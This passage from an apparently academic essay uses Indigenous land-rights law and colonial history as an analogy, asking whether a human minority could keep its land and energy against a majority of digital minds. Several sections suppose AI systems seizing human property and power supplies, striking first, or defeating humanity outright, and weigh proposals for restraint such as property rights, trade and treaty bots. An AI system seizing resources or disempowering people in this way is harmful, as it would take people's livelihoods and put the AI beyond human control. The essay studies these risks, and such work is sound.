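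Anthropologists disagree about when and where the scene took place. Kuper dates it to the first meeting of a UN forum in 1996. Barnard, in *Kalahari revisionism, Vienna and the 'indigenous peoples' debate*, corrects the venue to the Working Group on Indigenous Populations, and Patrick Wolfe, in the published discussion *The concept of indigeneity*, puts it in 1995. A newspaper report by Koch (1995), *Rightwingers hijack indigenous indaba*, supports the broad outline. It described an "Africa Indigenous People's Council" that was preparing resolutions for Geneva. The council's nominal convenor led the Rehoboth Basters of Namibia, but its secretariat's telephone numbers were for the offices of the Afrikaner Volksfront, which was campaigning for a Boer homeland.

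The Afrikaners had a distinct language, called themselves Indigenous and had just lost political power. Britain had also conquered the Boer republics in 1902. The Afrikaners' claim to be Indigenous failed because their ancestors had settled on other peoples' land and they themselves had recently subjugated those peoples. The UN special rapporteur's report *The situation of human rights and fundamental freedoms of indigenous people* identifies the Khoi-San as the Indigenous people whose lands had been taken in South Africa. White South Africans also still owned most of the country's farmland, so the Afrikaners had lost only part of their dominance.

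Humanity would have a better case in one respect, since it would not have taken the Earth from digital minds. But it would have a similar weakness if humans had used digital minds as unfree labour, then lost control and appealed to them for protection. Past domination does not always disqualify a people. Bello Bravo (2019), in *When is indigeneity*, asks whether the Inca were Indigenous or only the peoples they had conquered, and today Peru treats Quechua-speaking communities as Indigenous without distinguishing the descendants of rulers from those of subjects. But the Inca lost their empire to Spain, which they had never oppressed, whereas humans would be appealing to their own former victims, which is much less persuasive.

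### Kuper's objection and the replies

Kuper used the Boers to attack the whole category of Indigenous peoples. He argued that "indigenous" had become a polite word for "primitive", and that land rights based on ancient cultures end up depending on ancestry, because cultural tests exclude too many claimants. His example was Labrador, where Settlers of European descent had intermarried with Inuit for generations and shared their way of life. The government excluded them from collective land claims, but a lifelong resident of the city of St John's with enough Aboriginal ancestors could qualify without speaking any native language.

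The same objection would apply in an extreme form to humanity's claim. If humans and digital minds shared languages and customs, only biological descent would separate them. A person who had transferred her mind to a computer and kept her memories, family and home would be hard to classify. A rule that took away her share of human land would look much like the racial tests that Kuper had in mind.

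Several of the replies reject his picture of what Indigenous peoples want. Kenrick argues that they mostly seek the self-determination that other peoples already have and that states had denied them. Wolfe argues that the category concerns a relationship with colonisers over land rather than a list of primitive traits. These arguments answer the charge of romanticism well, but they give less support for counting humanity as an Indigenous people, because they base the status on a history of colonisation that humans as a species have not had.

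The critics also disagree about who decides whether a group is Indigenous. Barnard has no problem with classifying Afrikaners as Indigenous if they truly believe they are. Thuen replies that others must confirm the claim, ideally the Indigenous peoples of the world. The Working Group roughly followed this approach, relying on Indigenous organisations to point out improper claims to attend. Under such a rule, humanity would need Indigenous peoples to agree that it shares their status.

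### A status that others won

Those peoples would have reason to refuse. McMillan and Rigney, in *The Place of the First Peoples in the International Sphere*, describe indigeneity as a term first imposed on Indigenous peoples, who now use international law to hold states to account. According to the United Nations, Indigenous peoples' advocacy helped create the Working Group in 1982. If all humans counted as Indigenous, states and companies would gain the same status as the peoples who bring claims against them.

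Botswana's government already uses the word this broadly. Wolfe notes that it calls all its citizens indigenous, which leaves the San, whom it had moved off their land in the Kalahari, with nothing distinctive to claim. Applied to humanity, the label would put Fortescue's shareholders and the Yindjibarndi in one people with a common interest in the Pilbara, and would not help decide which of them should control the land.

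Humanity and existing Indigenous peoples could in principle both hold the status, so that humans jointly hold rights against digital minds while the Yindjibarndi keep their own against Fortescue. This would require a rule for disagreements between the larger people and the smaller one, which the Endorois case lacked. It would be safer to borrow particular protections, such as collective title or a requirement of consent, without calling humanity an Indigenous people.

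### What Indigenous authors have written about AI

In *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), four Indigenous writers, Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite, draw on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought, in which humans are not the centre of creation and can have kin who are not human. They propose bringing AI into these relationships, with obligations on both sides, and warn against treating it as a mere tool or a slave. Kite argues that these obligations extend to the stones and metals that machines are made from. The essay offers no rule for dividing scarce land or energy between humans and machines, but it does not assume that they must be rivals.

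Others write about what AI companies are doing now. *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a position paper that Lewis edited after workshops in Honolulu, calls for Indigenous communities to control how others collect and use their data. Keoni Mahelona and colleagues, who build Māori language technology, objected in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (2023) that OpenAI had trained a speech recognition system on recordings of the Māori language without the consent of Māori, who had fought for generations to keep the language alive. In their account, the colonisers are human companies that take another people's language to build a more capable product.

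## A human minority against digital claimants: how far the rules carry over

Digital minds would be harder to refuse than a human company, because they might need land and energy to live. Shulman and Bostrom argue that this is a problem for others besides utilitarians, who judge a policy by the total well-being it produces. Equal treatment, welfare payments and majority rule could together transfer most of what humans own to digital minds.

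### Why their claims could grow so fast

Humans need nine months to produce a baby and many years to raise an adult. A computer could copy an adult digital mind like any other program, if somebody supplies the hardware. Shulman and Bostrom expect hardware production to continue as long as the minds' work pays for it, so the digital population could grow as much in part of one human lifetime as a human population would in centuries. Competition between copies could then push wages down towards the cost of running a copy, which may be too little for a human to live on.

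Each digital mind could also gain more from the same resources. It would not need a house, fall ill or grow old, and faster hardware could give it more subjective time in each calendar year. Its designers might leave out the boredom that limits human pleasure, or give it wishes that take no resources to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. Satisfying a wish like that probably does no one much good, but the argument doesn't depend on such wishes. Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds could do better than humans, and low running costs matter on almost any view that gives these minds moral status.

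Suppose a state pays everyone the same basic income. As digital minds multiply, the payment shrinks until a human cannot survive on it. If the state instead spends its money where it buys the most life, it will fund a year for a digital mind before it funds a day for a human. Under majority rule, digital minds could also outvote humans on taxes, benefits and property law. They could take human land by ordinary legislation, perhaps by applying Paraguay's old test of rational use to human farms.

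### What 0.01 per cent would buy

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing resources: everything to humans, everything to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. For a utilitarian, the third option is almost as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. For humans, it might be more than 90 per cent as good as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world astronomically richer. Each side would therefore give up little to avoid the risk of getting nothing.

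The value of the offer depends on the total from which humans would get 0.01 per cent. That share of the world's land is about 15,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Northern Ireland, for some eight billion people. The same share of the Sun's output would be about 200,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) clearly mean the larger total, since they note in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that most future resources lie in outer space. They also suggest, more tentatively, that existing humanity should control a share such as 10 per cent, a thousand times as much. The compromise therefore works best once digital minds can use resources in space. Before then, they would compete with humans for the same rivers and power stations.

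A share of wealth is also different from a right to particular land. Digital minds could take a people's river and still honour the compromise by supplying energy from elsewhere. The Inter-American Court treats such substitutes as second best and requires the people to agree to them.

### Six hundred people and a dam

Suppose 600 people live by their own customs in a river valley their families have held for generations. They own a dam that supplies all their energy, including the power for the greenhouses that feed them. If one person's energy for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, as in Shulman and Bostrom's illustration, then one person's energy for a year could run 120 minds for a year, and a year's energy for all 600 people could run 72,000.

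In the full taking, a government elected by a digital majority proposes to take the dam's whole output for a data centre, pay for the land and move the families to a city. In the partial taking, the dam produces twice what the valley needs, and the government wants only the spare half. The data centre runs 72,000 minds in both cases, so they differ in harm but not in benefit.

The table covers the case where the 600 qualify under each rule and do not agree to the taking. A human community might qualify even if humanity as a whole could not count as an Indigenous people.

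| Rule | Full taking | Partial taking | Effect of the number of minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saramaka | Unlawful, because it would end their survival as a people | Lawful if necessary and proportionate, with the three safeguards | None above the survival limit; some below it |
| Article 27 | Unlawful, unless another basic right conflicts with it | Probably lawful | None, unless another basic right conflicts |
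| Tsilhqot'in | Unlawful, because it would deprive future generations of the land's benefit | Lawful if the government justifies it | None above the future-generations limit; some below it |
| Yindjibarndi | Lawful, with compensation | Lawful, with compensation | None on the amount |

Three of the four rules would stop the full taking, but the fourth, Article 27, might not. Norway's Supreme Court left open the possibility of balancing a minority's right to its culture against another basic right when the two conflict. If 72,000 minds would die without the dam, their lawyers would claim a right to life. The judges would then ask, as they did about wind power, whether the state could have found the energy elsewhere.

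None of the rules would clearly stop the partial taking. Under Saramaka, the spare power might resemble the gold that the Saramaka people had never traditionally used, so the human minority could get safeguards and a share of the benefits without owning the power. Under Article 27, the government might owe them nothing, since losing power they do not use would hardly affect their culture. In Canada, the government would have to weigh their loss against the expected benefits, and a data centre full of new minds would arguably serve two of the objectives accepted in Delgamuukw, hydroelectric power and the settlement of newcomers.

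Under the Australian rules, a court would award the same compensation whether the dam could power 72,000 digital minds or 72 million. If those minds earned wages, they could probably pay it out of the data centre's income.

### Why humans might want these rules

The limits that stop the full taking do not depend on how many people hold the land or how much they produce. Copying a digital mind makes a basic income and a vote worth less to humans, but it does not weaken the survival limit in Saramaka. A right to refuse would also protect the spare half. It would still permit trade, since the 600 might gladly give up the dam for a large enough share of the data centre's income.

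The survival limit would also require a digital majority to leave human communities enough of their farms and towns to go on living in their own way. Housing and feeding every human, which a rich digital society could do at trivial cost, would not satisfy it.

Shulman and Bostrom offer a useful test for any human privilege, which is to ask whether we would accept the same arrangement among humans. Indigenous land law passes, at least on paper, because large and wealthy societies have accepted that a few hundred people may keep land that others could use more productively. Shulman and Bostrom's own examples are the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family, all of whom societies support at considerable expense. A land right is safer than most such support because it depends less on goodwill. A rhino depends on the goodwill of its keepers, and the Endorois were in a similar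 position when Kenya offered them access to their lake instead of title.

### Claimants who need energy to live

Most of the rival claimants in the court cases wanted timber, ore or pasture and would have been poorer without it, whereas a digital mind might die without the resources it claims. The closest case involved the city of Tacna's need for water. The UN Human Rights Committee still ruled for Ángela Poma Poma, but it was not asked to choose between her pasture and 72,000 deaths. A rule developed for disputes with loggers may therefore be too harsh on digital minds whose survival is at stake.

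Much depends on whether the minds already exist. If the data centre would create them, refusing the dam deprives no existing mind of anything. That matters on a person-affecting view, which holds that morality concerns those who exist and gives no reason to create more. Shulman and Bostrom think most people would reject a strict version, because it would also remove any moral reason to protect future generations from climate change. A weaker version that gave existing beings extra weight would still help the 600.

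None of this helps if the minds are already running and about to lose electricity. A developer therefore has a reason to create minds first and ask for energy later. South Africa's Constitutional Court refused to reward early spending in the Wild Coast case. But making a company write off its costs harms only investors, whereas refusing energy would harm minds that had no part in the developer's decision.

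The conflict may be less severe with digital minds because a computer could store them and restart them when energy became available, whereas people without food or heat soon die. Bostrom and Shulman compare the emulation of a human brain to a person regaining consciousness after a coma. If storage is reliable, a court could ask digital minds to wait when it could not ask humans to. But the wait must end, because a mind that is never restarted has lost as much as one that is deleted.

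### Waldron's waterhole

Even if the human title was fair at first, it might later become unfair. In his 1992 essay *Superseding Historic Injustice*, Jeremy Waldron imagined groups on a savanna, each with its own waterhole. While water is plentiful, each group may keep the others away, but if drought leaves only one waterhole, its owners have to share it. Waldron then supposed that outsiders had forced their way in before the drought. They acted unjustly, but once the other waterholes dry up they are entitled to stay, because the change in circumstances has superseded the injustice.

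Digital minds could use Waldron's argument without having wronged anyone. They could say that humans were entitled to the world's energy when nobody else needed it, and that 72,000 new claimants have changed what justice requires. This is more persuasive than the productive-use argument because it rests on need, but it is also more limited because the owners of the waterhole still get to drink. It might justify the partial taking, but it would not justify moving the 600 out so that others could have everything.

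A. John Simmons replied to this kind of argument in *Historical Rights and Fair Shares* (1995). He accepted that a growing population can reduce how much land a group may justly keep, but argued that it still has a claim to a fair share of the particular land it lost. On that view, the valley's people might have to give up power but could insist on staying in the valley. Jeff Spinner-Halev, in *From Historical to Enduring Injustice* (2007), objected that many of these injustices have never ended. His objection matters less to the 600, who still have their land, than it would to humans whom a digital state had already dispossessed.

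Also, nobody caused Waldron's drought, whereas somebody would have to decide to run another 72,000 minds. If new copies always created new entitlements, whoever copied fastest could claim everyone else's land. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a remedy. They imagine that humans could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste, and they expect that societies would then limit reproduction, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond that covers the child's needs. A similar rule for digital minds would require creators to secure the energy in advance. This would prevent much of the scarcity but would not settle what to do about minds whose creators broke the rule.

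Waldron's argument is strongest against the large part of human wealth that Indigenous land law was never meant to protect. Humans now own nearly all the world's farmland, power stations and computers. Most could not show that losing a share in a distant power company would end their way of life, so they would have to rely on ordinary property law, which usually lets a state take property if it pays for it.

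### Would the stronger side have a reason to obey?

Every rule in the table works only if a government follows it. Kenya has ignored an order to title Ogiek land, and a digital state might be far more powerful than Kenya. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that self-interest could protect humans anyway. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI companies. He notes that Alaska contains about a trillion dollars of non-federal property, and that the other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it. He thinks they refrain mainly because other owners would fear being next and the economy would suffer. He argues that AI systems would have the same reason to leave humans alone if the law let them own property, even if humans no longer did any useful work.

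He points to Russia after 1917, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and seized peasants' crops, and output collapsed. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, which weakens the example. And the Bolsheviks attacked property in general, whereas AI systems might attack only the property of humans.

In episode 48 of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, host Daniel Filan raised the problem with Assadi that AI systems could take property from those who produce nothing and leave productive owners alone. Assadi answered that today's productive systems will become obsolete too, so they would be setting a precedent against themselves. Filan replied that AI systems may be easier to upgrade than people, so they might never expect to become unproductive. Assadi thought humans might be upgraded as well.

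Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, rely on trade instead. They argue that under present law, humans and AI systems with conflicting goals each have reason to strike first. In their simplified model, a side that attacks a peaceful rival gains 5,000 units, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. If AI systems could make enforceable contracts, each side would gain 3 units per exchange. After 1,667 exchanges, each would have gained more than from a successful attack, and trade could continue. The figures are illustrative and ignore the lower value of distant gains. Mutual attack remains a stable outcome in the model, so peace still requires each side to expect the other to cooperate.

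The trade argument works only if humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein explain that this may be true even if AI systems do every job better. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour might pay an accountant $300 to prepare a tax return that she could finish in half an hour, because that half-hour is worth $500 to her. An AI system short of computer chips might hire humans for the same reason, since people don't run on chips. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein concede that a system short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". The 600 and their dam are in that position, so the trade argument fails in the case that Shulman and Bostrom's illustration makes most pressing.

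Assadi's argument could still apply there because it doesn't depend on human labour, but it does need many AI systems of differing ability to hold property under a shared legal system for a long time. He accepts that a single system that quickly surpassed everyone would have no such reason for restraint. Salib and Goldstein likewise expect cooperation to fail if an AI system could defeat humanity with little loss to itself. They would deny AI systems any right to reproduce or improve themselves, partly to keep the gap between them and humans from growing too wide.

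### Conquest as a precedent

Others cite colonial history as evidence that property does not survive a large gap in power. According to AXRP, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has made this argument. Assadi replied there that conquerors seldom took everything. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, the city of Tlaxcala kept some of its land, and the rulers of Hyderabad kept their property throughout British rule in India. Conquerors often preferred to tax the existing rulers.

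These examples show that the weak do not always lose everything, but they offer the weak little reassurance. Princes kept estates because they were useful to the new rulers, and most of their subjects were not in that position. Humans who did no work in a digital economy would have less to offer than a prince who could collect taxes.

The Cherokee are a harder example for Assadi. He contrasts Andrew Jackson, who expelled them, with Thomas Jefferson, who wanted Indigenous nations to take up modern farming so that they would need less land. In the interview, Assadi suggested that they might have needed only about a tenth of it, leaving the rest for the United States. He called Jefferson's plan economically rational, without calling it just, and agreed that it involved some expropriation. The plan is also the productive-use argument in almost its original form. Humans could lose nine tenths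 of their land under pressure, and a forecast that they will not lose everything would still be correct.

Assadi argues that Jackson's policy was irrational because it made other nations distrust American promises and led to costlier wars. These harms were real, but the United States could withstand them. Settlers and investors kept buying American land because they could see that the government was taking it from Indigenous nations and not from people like them. English landowners had likewise felt secure while Parliament ended other people's rights to use common land. Both cases support Filan's worry that a government can confine expropriation to one group without frightening everyone else.

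A shared legal system did not protect the Cherokee from dispossession either. They had treaties with the United States, and in 1832 its Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory, but soldiers removed most of them within six years.

Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case of a total expropriation that served the conquerors' interests. He says Tasmanians had no authorities with whom settlers could negotiate, and that the two sides shared no property system. The historian Henry Reynolds has argued that Tasmanian leaders did negotiate an end to the fighting and the colonial government then broke its promises. If Reynolds is right, Tasmania shows that even a negotiated settlement may not protect a group that can no longer enforce it.

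Historical comparisons may also understate how long protection would have to last. Bostrom and Shulman warn that wars, revolutions and expropriations could happen on digital timescales. If a society had one such upheaval every 200 years, and its digital successor went through events a thousand times faster, humans would face one about every ten weeks. An institution that had protected property for centuries of human history would be nowhere near stable enough.

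One proposal is that treaty bots, AI systems designed to enforce agreements, could protect minority rights. If the stronger party designs the system, the weaker party might not notice a flaw hidden in it. The weaker party could instead design the system and let the stronger party inspect it, but it might not be able to build one good enough.

Shulman and Bostrom also propose creating a majority of digital minds who want to preserve human rights. FPIC does not allow an oil company to set up a friendly community to sign its contract, and designing voters to hold the desired views looks worse. They reply that programmers have to give a new mind some preferences, so there may be no neutral alternative. This is a fair answer if those minds live well and remain free to change their views, but that freedom would make the protection for humans less certain.

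### Is it unjust to favour humans?

If a digital mind has the same experiences and abilities as a human, a law that gives it less because it runs on a computer looks like racial discrimination. Shulman and Bostrom take this objection seriously and propose that a mind's moral status should not depend on the material it runs on or how it came into existence. Some people would defend such a law by arguing that communities may favour their own members, as states do when they spend more on citizens than on poorer foreigners. But a digital mind that has worked in a town for years may belong to that community more than a human stranger on another continent does.

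Equal moral status does not always require identical treatment. Shulman and Bostrom note that if people could duplicate themselves at will, a fair constitution might make the copies share one vote, because otherwise whoever could afford the most copies would win elections. A limit on gaining votes or claims to income by copying oneself could therefore apply to humans and digital minds alike, although in practice it would mainly restrict digital minds.

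Land rights can be similarly neutral. The Saramaka's depended on neither race nor first arrival. A rule that protected any community's base for survival would cover both the 600 people in the valley and a long-established digital community whose servers stood on land that humans wanted for farming.

A neutral rule would still be unfair if it preserved a distribution that humans had reached by excluding everyone else. No AI system can own anything at present, so humans would hold everything and digital minds nothing when such a rule took effect. Digital minds could reasonably refuse to accept that as a fair starting point, especially if their unpaid work had produced much of the wealth. Assadi, like Salib and Goldstein, wants AI systems to be able to earn and own property for the sake of human safety. The same reform would help answer this objection, because digital minds could acquire land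 and energy before anyone had to decide whether to take them from humans.
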